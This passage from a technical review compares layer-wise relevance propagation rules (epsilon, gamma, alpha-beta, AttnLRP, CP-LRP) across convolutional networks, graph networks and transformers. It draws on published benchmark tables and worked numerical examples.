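Two scores compare each heatmap with the recorded object. Mass accuracy is the share of relevance that falls on the object. Rank accuracy is the fraction of the K pixels with the highest relevance that lie on the object, where K is the number of pixels in the object. A few extreme pixels can greatly change mass accuracy but hardly affect rank accuracy.

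| Method, simple questions | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| α1β0 in hidden layers, zB at the input | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| α1β0 in every layer | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Gradient × input | 0.43 | 0.31 |

Using LRP-ε in the last three layers and α1β0 in the layers below gave results equal to or slightly worse than the best setting. Extending LRP-ε to all the dense layers gave consistently worse results, and using it in every layer gave very poor ones. Arras and colleagues give no figures for these variants. Since their ε was only 0.001, the very poor results with LRP-ε in every layer are what one would expect from the low scores of gradient × input.

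The mass accuracies are not comparable with µ. Arras and colleagues tried ten ways of combining the three colour channels into one positive score per pixel, and the ones that gave the highest mass accuracy squared the relevance. Squaring favours concentrated maps. If a pixel on the object has a relevance of 3 and a pixel outside it has a relevance of 1, the object's share is 0.75 before squaring and 0.9 after.

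The benchmark also doesn't measure the main advantage of a composite, which is that it should help separate the evidence for different answers, because it only tests maps for the answer the network chose.

Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, measured how much the map depends on the answer being explained, using the same kind of network. They compared each map with the map for another answer chosen at random, and scored the similarity on a scale where 1 means practically identical. With α1β0 in the hidden layers and zB at the input, the scores were between 0.98 and 1. The rules that located the objects best therefore produced almost the same map for a wrong answer, as Sixt and Landgraf had observed.

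Arras and colleagues argue that people overrate class sensitivity in heatmaps for ordinary image classifiers. Such a network detects the same features for every class, and only its last layer weights them differently, so similar heatmaps are to be expected. But this does not help a user who wants to know why the network answered "metal" and not "rubber", because that depends on the final weights.

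### Several measures on the same maps

Pahde and colleagues also applied several measures to four convolutional networks, using up to 640 images from each of 50 ImageNet classes. They compared α1β0 in every layer with two composites from Zennit. One is built around α2β1. The other, EpsilonPlus, uses LRP-ε in the dense layers and α1β0 in the convolutions. The table shows the results after merging batch normalisation into the neighbouring layers:

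| Network | Rules | Average drop in deletion test | Relevance inside the box | Similarity to another class's map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | α1β0 everywhere | 0.36 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| VGG-16 | α2β1 composite | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| VGG-16 | EpsilonPlus | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| ResNet-18 | α1β0 everywhere | 0.29 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| ResNet-18 | α2β1 composite | 0.32 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| ResNet-18 | EpsilonPlus | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
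| EfficientNet-B0 | α1β0 everywhere | 0.27 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | α2β1 composite | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | EpsilonPlus | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| DenseNet-121 | α1β0 everywhere | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| DenseNet-121 | α2β1 composite | 0.33 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| DenseNet-121 | EpsilonPlus | 0.33 | 0.77 | 0.48 |

On VGG-16, replacing uniform α1β0 with EpsilonPlus hardly changes the relevance inside the box, but it cuts the similarity between classes from 1.00 to 0.54. A localisation test on photographs with one main object can therefore miss this similarity, which is the most serious fault of α1β0. The choice between EpsilonPlus and the α2β1 composite depends on the network. The α2β1 composite puts the most relevance inside the box on three of the networks, but it has the lowest score in the deletion test on EfficientNet-B0.

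Preparing the network can matter more than choosing the rule. In DenseNet-121, batch normalisation comes before the ReLU and receives inputs from many earlier blocks, so it cannot simply be merged into the convolution before it. Pahde and colleagues swap its order with the ReLU, adjust the ReLU's threshold to keep the output the same, and merge it into the following convolution. For uniform α1β0, this raises the average drop from 0.15 to 0.31 and the relevance inside the box from 0.53 to 0.73. Once the network is prepared, the three sets of rules differ by only 0.02 in average drop.

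Merging does not always help. On ResNet-18 it leaves the average drop unchanged, and on EfficientNet-B0 it lowers the result for the α2β1 composite from 0.29 to 0.20. In several cases it also makes the maps for different classes more alike. Pahde and colleagues explain that maps concentrated on the object resemble each other more, and they advise caution with this measure of similarity.

### Four rules on one graph network

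Higgins, Laponogov and colleagues (2026) include the epsilon, gamma and alpha-beta rules in a more recent comparison, *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs*. They study networks that classify graphs, with the aim of finding genes involved in cancer. For their tests, they generated small graphs of 8 to 12 nodes, with one number at each node. Most of the numbers are noise, but those in a few signal nodes are shifted upwards for one class and downwards for the other.

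The signal took four forms: a single node (the "needle"), a hub with its neighbours, a connected group of five nodes (the "pathway") and a chain of five nodes with increasing strength (the "cascade"). For each form, they trained a network with three graph layers, kept it fixed and changed only the LRP rule. The table gives the share of positive relevance on the signal nodes:

| Signal | LRP-ε | LRP-γ | LRP-αβ | α1β0 |
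|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Pathway | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Cascade | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Needle | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.17 |

For the first three forms, LRP-ε and LRP-γ also gave the highest score to a signal node in every test graph, while the other two rules did so in 60 to 64 per cent of the graphs. An even spread would give the five signal nodes of a pathway or cascade a 0.42 share of the relevance, and α1β0 did only moderately better.

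Much of this gap may come from the input layer. In about half the graphs, the signal nodes have negative values. The α1β0 version in this experiment sets negative inputs to zero, so it can pass little or no relevance to those nodes. The hit rates support this explanation. On cascades, α1β0 ranked at least one of the five signal nodes in the top five only 87 per cent of the time, while a random ranking of the twelve nodes would do so about 97 per cent of the time. An input rule designed for negative values might have narrowed the gap considerably.

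The tasks also suit rules close to gradient × input. The class depends on a weighted sum of the node values, and a network with only three graph layers should have little gradient noise. The good results for LRP-ε are therefore little evidence of how well it would work throughout VGG-16. Higgins and colleagues do not state their values of γ, α and β, so the ranking is hard to apply elsewhere.

They conclude from the needle results that all the rules have difficulty with very sparse signals. But the network in that comparison classified only 80 per cent of the test graphs correctly. For another experiment in the same paper, they trained a needle network that made no errors, and LRP-ε put 65 per cent of its absolute relevance on the deciding node, compared with 16 per cent in the first network. The scores may be low mainly because the first network had not learned to use the right node, in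 which case a faithful heatmap ought to score badly.

### Searching for the best settings

Pahde and colleagues searched over parameters of the gamma rule instead of comparing a few fixed rules. They used VGG-13, a smaller relative of VGG-16, and divided its layers into four groups, three convolutional and one dense. Each group was given one of six values of γ between 0 and 10. Each combination can be run with or without merging batch normalisation, which gives 2 · 6⁴ = 2,592 configurations.

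The best configuration differed between measures, but a high γ in the convolutions nearest the image appeared beneficial by all of them. The γ in these layers also largely determined how much a map changed when the input changed slightly. The γ in the dense layers had the most influence on how much the map depended on the class. These results agree with the reasons for using a composite, which gives more weight to positive contributions near the pixels and treats positive and negative ones alike near the output.

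The published curves show the effect of γ in one group of layers, averaged over all settings of γ in the other three groups. They can show which layers matter for which measure, but not whether the best γ for one group depends on the values used in the others.

*EVO-LRP* (2025) gives every trainable layer of VGG-16 its own parameter and tunes the parameters with an evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies the best candidates and keeps the ones that score highest. The search used 64 ImageNet images and optimised one of three measures: faithfulness, sparseness or sensitivity to small changes in the input. The faithfulness measure correlates the relevance of sets of pixels with the change in the output when those pixels are hidden.

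| Measure | Better if | LRP-0 | Tuned LRP-ε | Tuned LRP-αβ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Higher | 0.086 | 0.058 | 1.46 |
| Sparseness | Higher | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Sensitivity | Lower | 1.16 | 0.85 | 0.27 |

The tuned alpha-beta rule appears far better than LRP-0 on all three, but the reported faithfulness and sparseness values are inconsistent with the definitions printed in *EVO-LRP*. The paper defines faithfulness as the absolute value of a correlation, which cannot exceed 1, so a value of 1.46 must measure something else. Its formula for sparseness divides the sum of the absolute scores by the square root of the sum of their squares, which is never below 1 and is smallest for the sparsest maps.

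The result for LRP-ε is puzzling too. With a tiny ε, the rule is practically LRP-0, so a search for the most faithful setting should have reached at least 0.086. Either the search range excluded such small values, or the settings found on 64 images did not work as well on others.

### Tuning to a measure or to an expectation

All three measures in *EVO-LRP* can reward a poor explanation. A map with one bright pixel is as sparse as possible, and a map that never changes is perfectly insensitive to the input. Localisation has the same problem, because a program that outlined the labelled object without looking at the classifier would get a perfect µ. LRP rules cannot produce such extreme cases because they must use the network's weights and activations, but tuning one parameter for each of VGG-16's 16 trainable layers gives more ways to improve a score without improving the explanation than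 choosing between two composites.

The maps in *EVO-LRP* depended heavily on the tuning target. Tuning for faithfulness or low sensitivity produced maps that marked broad regions, while tuning for sparseness produced sharp red and blue lines along the edges of objects. *EVO-LRP* describes this edge detection as a valuable property of the method. But the classifier, VGG-16, was the same in both cases, so someone who saw only the edge maps could wrongly conclude that it recognises objects mainly by their outlines.

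Arras and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the best variant of each method using the same simple questions on which they reported its score, without the separate test set that is usual in machine learning. They then used those variants on the complex questions, where the best LRP setting still had a mass accuracy of 0.82 on the most narrowly defined target objects. This makes it less likely that the result depends on the particular questions, although the images and the network were the same. They add that users ordinarily have no such benchmark to tune against, and that an ideal method would have no free parameters.

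Human expectations can act as a target in the same way. Kohlbrenner and colleagues say that the composite maps agree better with intuition about where relevance should fall, assuming that the model understands objects. But people often use heatmaps to test that assumption. If they chose the rules because the resulting maps highlight objects, the maps may understate how much a classifier relies on the background, so a clean outline of the object is weak evidence that the classifier is sound.

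Pahde and colleagues suggest that one could also search for LRP settings that reproduce the maps of a slower method, such as SHAP, which is based on Shapley values. This would replace the assumption that the network relies on the object with the assumption that the slower method is right.

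## Which rules work in transformers?

A transformer represents its input as tokens, such as pieces of words or patches of an image, each with a vector of numbers. Most of its weights are in linear layers, so the LRP rules apply to much of the network. But the VGG-16 recipe relies on ReLUs to keep activations non-negative and to switch off neurons with negative pre-activations, and many transformers have no ReLUs. Transformers also multiply and divide input-dependent quantities by one another, and researchers have added separate rules for those operations. For the linear layers, researchers mostly use LRP-ε in language models and LRP-γ in vision transformers.

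### Negative activations and normalisation

Every transformer block contains layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a token's activations from each activation and divides by their standard deviation. Many inputs to the next linear layer are therefore negative, and the original form of LRP-γ does not handle negative inputs correctly.

Many transformers also replace ReLU with GELU, which multiplies a pre-activation z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. GELU turns 1 into 0.84 and −1 into −0.16, whereas ReLU would turn −1 into zero. A neuron with a negative pre-activation can therefore still carry relevance. So can negative outputs of the many linear layers that have no activation function after them. LRP-γ can divide by zero in such cases, as it did for neuron E.

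LRP passes relevance through GELU unchanged, which can give a different result from gradient × input. For example, at a pre-activation of −1, GELU outputs about −0.16 and has a slope of about −0.08. If the output has a weight of 1, LRP assigns the pre-activation a relevance of about −0.16, while gradient × input assigns it about +0.08. With ReLU, the two methods agree.

The division in layer normalisation causes a larger discrepancy. Suppose a simplified normalisation divides the vector (3, 4) by its length, 5, and the explained output is the first result, 0.6. Gradient × input assigns +0.384 to the 3 and −0.384 to the 4, which sum to zero rather than 0.6. The sum is zero for every vector, because scaling all its numbers by the same positive factor leaves the output unchanged. In 2022, Ali and colleagues proposed holding the divisor constant during the backward pass. This treats the normalisation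 as a linear layer, so the 3 receives 0.6 and the 4 receives 0.

### Two treatments of attention

Attention is the operation that moves information between tokens. Linear layers compute a query, a key and a value for each token. The product of one token's query and another's key gives a score, and a softmax turns the scores into attention weights that sum to 1. The output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight.

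Suppose a token attends to two others with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and their values are 5 and 10. The output is 4 + 2 = 6, and its relevance is also 6. CP-LRP, the method of Ali and colleagues, holds the attention weights constant, so the values receive relevance of 4 and 2. The queries and keys receive none, even if a word matters only because it directs attention to another word. LRP-all treats the gates in an LSTM the same way.

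In 2024, Achtibat and colleagues proposed AttnLRP to include that influence. It splits the relevance of each product equally, so in the example the values receive 2 and 1, and the attention weights also receive 2 and 1. It then passes the weights' relevance through the softmax with gradient × input. For a score x_i with attention weight s_i and relevance R_i at the weight, the rule is

relevance of x_i = x_i (R_i − s_i Σ_j R_j)

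Scores of 1.39 and 0 give weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The first score therefore receives a relevance of 1.39 · (2 − 0.8 · 3) ≈ −0.55, and the second receives 0. The negative sign makes sense because raising the first score would move attention from the value of 10 to the value of 5 and lower the output. AttnLRP then divides each score's relevance equally between the query and the key.

The softmax step received 3 units and passed down −0.55, so it does not conserve relevance. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) compares the difference to the share of relevance that a bias absorbs in a linear layer, since a softmax has non-zero outputs even when all its inputs are zero.

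### LRP-ε in language models

The linear layers still need a rule after attention, normalisation and GELU are handled. Arras and colleagues use LRP-ε because it has worked well for text, while other rules have worked better in vision, particularly in convolutional layers. This empirical reason is in addition to the problem with negative inputs.

Here ε only prevents division by zero. Arras and colleagues derive the scores for ε = 0 and compute them without any division, using gradient × input on a modified network. They hold the attention weights and the divisors of the normalisation layers constant, and replace GELU with multiplication by the constant GELU(z) / z. None of these changes affects the network's output. Arras and colleagues see it as an advantage that they don't need ε, since its value is somewhat arbitrary.

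They tested the method on about 28,500 Wikipedia sentences in which the verb has to agree with its subject. Each sentence has at least one noun of the opposite number between the two, as in "the keys to the cabinet are". They explained the difference between the model's scores for the two verb forms, using only sentences where the model chose correctly. The table gives the share of sentences in which a part of the subject was among the two tokens with the highest relevance:

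| Model | CP-LRP | AttnLRP | Gradient × input | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.688 | 0.775 | 0.292 | 0.080 |
| BERT-large | 0.560 | 0.641 | 0.212 | 0.080 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.738 | 0.705 | 0.262 | 0.277 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.823 | 0.779 | 0.321 | 0.277 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.690 | 0.884 | 0.365 | 0.241 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.747 | 0.885 | 0.377 | 0.241 |

All three methods amount to LRP-0 in the linear layers, so the large gap between gradient × input and the two versions of LRP must come from how they treat attention, normalisation and activation functions. On GPT-2 small, plain gradient × input does no better than random scores, although it treats the linear layers the same way as CP-LRP.

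AttnLRP performs better than CP-LRP on BERT and Llama, but worse on GPT-2. Arras and colleagues cannot explain this difference, since the models have mostly similar components. ALTI-Logit, which does not pass relevance back through the feed-forward layers, beat both methods on GPT-2, with scores of 0.867 and 0.885.

The experiment shows that LRP-0 can work in the linear layers of a language model. It did not include LRP-γ or LRP-αβ, so it does not show that LRP-0 works better than the alternatives. LRP-0 may work there partly because a word's score is a sum over its whole embedding (768 numbers in BERT-base), so noise of opposite signs can cancel. Skip connections may also help, since Balduzzi and colleagues found that they reduce the shattering of gradients.

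### α1β0 from a modified gradient × input

The same technique can produce α1β0. Arras and colleagues rewrite the pre-activation of a neuron as

z_k = P_k · [z_k / P_k]

and hold the fraction in square brackets constant. The value of z_k doesn't change, but the derivative now passes only through P_k, the sum of the positive contributions. For neuron A, P = 5 and z = 3, so the constant is 0.6. The derivatives of P with respect to the three inputs are 4, 1 and 0. Multiplying them by 0.6, by the activations of 1 and by the relevance per unit of output, which is also 1, gives +2.4, +0.6 and 0. These are A's α1β0 scores. If P is zero, the program holds the whole output constant, and the neuron passes down nothing.

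This version also handles negative inputs correctly. If an activation is negative, P includes its contribution only when the weight is also negative, and the automatic derivative accounts for this. Replacing negative weights with zero would discard that contribution.

Negative pre-activations are common in a transformer's hidden layers and can still give the inputs scores of the wrong sign. Arras and colleagues include α1β0 for completeness, noting that it has no parameter to tune, but do not test it on their language models.

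### Leaving out one word at a time

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You et al., 2025) compares LRP scores with the effect of removing each input. The leave-one-out score of a word is how much the class score falls when the model can no longer attend to that word. For a linear model, LRP-0 gives exactly the leave-one-out score, because removing input i lowers the output by w_i x_i. The paper therefore looks for the cause of disagreement in the attention rules.

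Splitting relevance equally between the factors of a product makes the explanation depend on the order of multiplication. Take 2 · 3 · 4 = 24. If the network first multiplies 2 by 3, the equal split gives 12 to the 4 and 6 each to the 2 and the 3. If it first multiplies 3 by 4, the 2 gets 12 and the others get 6 each. The function is the same in both cases, and setting any factor to zero lowers the output by 24.

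(The three leave-one-out scores sum to 72, so no method that conserves relevance could reproduce them exactly. The comparisons below use correlations, which ignore the overall scale.)

To test this in a network, they trained attention models without a softmax on small images of handwritten digits. Two versions had the same weights and computed the same function but multiplied the query, key and value matrices in a different order. AttnLRP's scores for the two versions had a correlation of 0.79 instead of 1. The two sets of scores had correlations of 0.07 and −0.07 with leave-one-out. The models classified only 85 per cent of digits correctly, and real transformers have a softmax between the two products, so the size of the effect may be different in real transformers.

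The test on BERT-base used sentences from the SST collection and longer film reviews from IMDB:

| Measure | AttnLRP | CP-LRP | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST, correlation with leave-one-out | 0.22 | 0.52 | 1 |
| SST, deletion test | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| IMDB, correlation with leave-one-out | 0.25 | 0.26 | 1 |
| IMDB, deletion test | 6.36 | 6.75 | 3.14 |

The deletion test compares removing the least relevant words first with removing the most relevant first, and a larger difference is better. On SST, holding the attention weights constant, as CP-LRP does, more than doubles the correlation. Most of the gain comes from the later layers. Holding the weights constant only in the last six of the twelve layers gives a correlation of 0.55, compared with 0.29 for only the first six. You et al. conclude that the softmax rule is a major source of error.

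On IMDB, the choice between the two versions of LRP hardly affects the correlation, and leave-one-out does much worse than either version in the deletion test. Many words in a long review can express the same opinion, so removing one of them may change little. For such reviews, low agreement with leave-one-out is weak evidence against an explanation.

The study attributes the weak agreement between LRP and leave-one-out to the attention rules rather than the rule for linear layers, which it never varies. The exact match between LRP-0 and leave-one-out holds only for a linear model. BERT has GELU and normalisation between its linear layers, so a different rule in those layers could raise or lower the agreement.

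### LRP-γ in vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and turns each into a token with a convolution. People usually want a score for every pixel, and a pixel has only three colour values over which noise can cancel. Researchers use LRP-γ to address this problem, which language models don't have.

*Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) follows AttnLRP's settings for the vision transformer ViT-B/16, using LRP-γ with γ = 0.001 in the linear layers and γ = 130 in the convolution. In practice, these values make LRP-γ behave like two different rules. At γ = 0.001, neuron B's scores are +114, +29 and −140, close to its LRP-0 scores of +120, +30 and −147. At γ = 130, neuron A's scores are +2.41, +0.60 and −0.01, almost the same as under α1β0.

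This resembles the composite for convolutional networks, which also favours positive contributions only near the pixels. But the convolution receives normalised pixel values, many of them negative, and the printed formula doesn't account for negative inputs. Neuron H receives pixel values of 0.5, −0.5 and −1, which contribute +2, −1 and +2. If the neuron's relevance is 3 and γ = 130, the formula gives the pixels about +5.91, −2.95 and +0.05. The third pixel contributed as much as the first but gets almost nothing, because its weight is negative. The zB rule gave that pixel +1.09.

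The maps still did well in a deletion test. The area between the curve for removing the least relevant patches first and the curve for removing the most relevant first was 1.46, compared with 0.10 for integrated gradients and about zero for gradient × input. The existing AttnLRP software also scored 1.46. Lee and Millan Arias had tuned their own software's settings to imitate it, so the equal scores show that their software works but cannot be used to compare rules.

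They also applied γ = 0.001 in the linear layers of two language models that answer questions by marking a passage in a text. The token with the highest relevance lay inside the model's answer in 97.5 per cent of cases for RoBERTa-large and 98.6 per cent for Flan-T5-large. Because γ is so small, these results are further evidence that a rule close to LRP-0 can work for text.

### Stabilising every operation

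Lee and Millan Arias's software, DynamicLRP, assigns a rule to each basic operation in a network, such as multiplication or addition, instead of to each layer. Its rules for 47 operations covered 99.92 per cent of the steps in 15 networks of very different designs.

Working at this level means deciding how to stabilise operations that a layer-based program would not treat separately. For example, a skip connection adds a block's input to its output. Suppose the input is 5 and the block adds −4.9. If the sum, 0.1, has a relevance of 3, LRP-0 gives the two parts +150 and −147. An addition can therefore cause the same instability as neuron B, and a transformer has such additions in every block.

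For a sum a + b, Lee and Millan Arias suggest sharing relevance in proportion to |a| and |b|. The two parts then receive about 1.52 and 1.48. The denominator, |a| + |b|, is small only when both parts are, so the rule is stable without a large ε and conserves relevance. However, it gives positive relevance to a block that almost cancelled the signal, and Bach and colleagues rejected sharing by absolute size for this reason. CP-LRP and AttnLRP, computed with gradients, use LRP-0 for these additions, which keeps the signs.

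For the other operations, the printed formulas add a small ε to the denominator without giving it the denominator's sign. The sign matters here, though it usually did not in ReLU networks, because attention outputs can be negative. Still, a tiny ε will rarely come close to cancelling an output. Lee and Millan Arias do not test the stabilisers separately, so the good results for whole networks do not show whether sharing relevance by absolute size helps or harms the explanation.

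### One γ for many vision transformers

*HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed discussion of γ in transformers. It covers hierarchical vision transformers, which merge neighbouring tokens from stage to stage, much as pooling does in a convolutional network. Its method, also called HiLRP, sorts a network's operations into four groups: linear maps; products of two input-dependent quantities; normalisations and gates; and rearrangements. The method uses CP-LRP for attention and LRP-γ for linear and convolutional layers. The standard setting is γ = 0.25, but it uses 0.05 for the convolutions in EfficientViT, which combines convolutions with a form of softmax-free attention.

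Nishankar and colleagues chose CP-LRP because it kept 82 per cent of the relevance in their comparison, while AttnLRP's softmax rule kept 29 per cent. AttnLRP located objects better on the standard vision transformer ViT-B, but they accept CP-LRP's poorer localisation because they want the scores to add up to the class score.

Their main experiment measures how far they succeed. They compared HiLRP with AttnLRP extended to the same networks without rules for merging tokens. The table shows the share of 100 images in which the highest-scoring pixel lay on the object, and the sum of the pixel scores divided by the class score, which should be 1:

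| Network | AttnLRP, pixel on object | AttnLRP, sum | HiLRP, pixel on object | HiLRP, sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 0.98 | 3.08 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| PVT-v2-b2 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.38 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.84 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.35 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.16 |

The zeros arise when a program misses a normalisation layer and uses its ordinary gradient, as in the example with the vector (3, 4). The maps still located the objects, so a localisation test would not have revealed the error. HiLRP avoids the zeros, but on EfficientViT-B1 the relevance it assigns to the pixels adds up to only 13 per cent of the class score. Nishankar and colleagues claim exact conservation only for tokens and attribute the loss to LRP-γ in the convolutions that process the pixels. Their printed formula for LRP-γ would lose relevance only to a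 tiny ε, so the loss must involve something the formula omits, perhaps the biases.

### Visual quality against sign balance

Nishankar and colleagues describe γ as a trade-off, because a larger γ removes noise from the map but favours positive evidence over negative. They argue that the choice of γ does not affect whether the explanation is valid, since LRP-γ conserves relevance at any setting.

Their test of different γ values supports this only for some networks. On Swin and PVT-v2, relevance was conserved at every γ, and only the map changed. On EfficientViT-B2, the total relevance grew sharply as γ approached zero and recovered only at the largest value tested. At the standard value, the total was still somewhat too high. These results are hard to reconcile with the lower γ they use in EfficientViT's convolutions, or with the main experiment, where relevance summed to 0.35, a shortfall.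 Localisation depended on γ in every network. They suggest choosing γ separately for each layer while keeping relevance conserved.

The argument also leaves out negative inputs. HiLRP's formula enlarges positive weights regardless of the activation's sign, and the paper's main text does not discuss how this differs from enlarging positive contributions. Its rule for merging tokens has the same problem. Nishankar and colleagues say the rule shares relevance among positive contributions, but the formula selects positive weights, and the merged tokens may already have passed through layer normalisation, which can produce negative values.

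When activations are negative, LRP-γ can fail to reduce the cancellation or can reverse the sign of every score, as the earlier examples of neuron B showed. The reversed scores still sum to the relevance received, so checking conservation, HiLRP's main test of validity, cannot detect the reversal. The generalised gamma rule would avoid both problems.

Some evidence suggests that such errors do not dominate HiLRP's maps. On 50 images, Nishankar and colleagues compared the relevance HiLRP assigned to image regions with estimated Shapley values. The rank correlation was 0.53 on Swin-T and PVT-v2 and 0.42 on EfficientViT-B2, against 0.19 to 0.28 for integrated gradients. Comparing the original and generalised gamma rules on the same networks would show how much of the remaining disagreement comes from negative inputs.

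Recommended values of γ for vision transformers range from 0.001, for the linear layers of ViT-B/16, to 1,000, which Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan found appropriate for SwinV2-T. When the inputs include both positive and negative values, the original formula no longer multiplies the ratio of positive to negative relevance by 1 + γ, so a value that works in one transformer may have a different effect in another.
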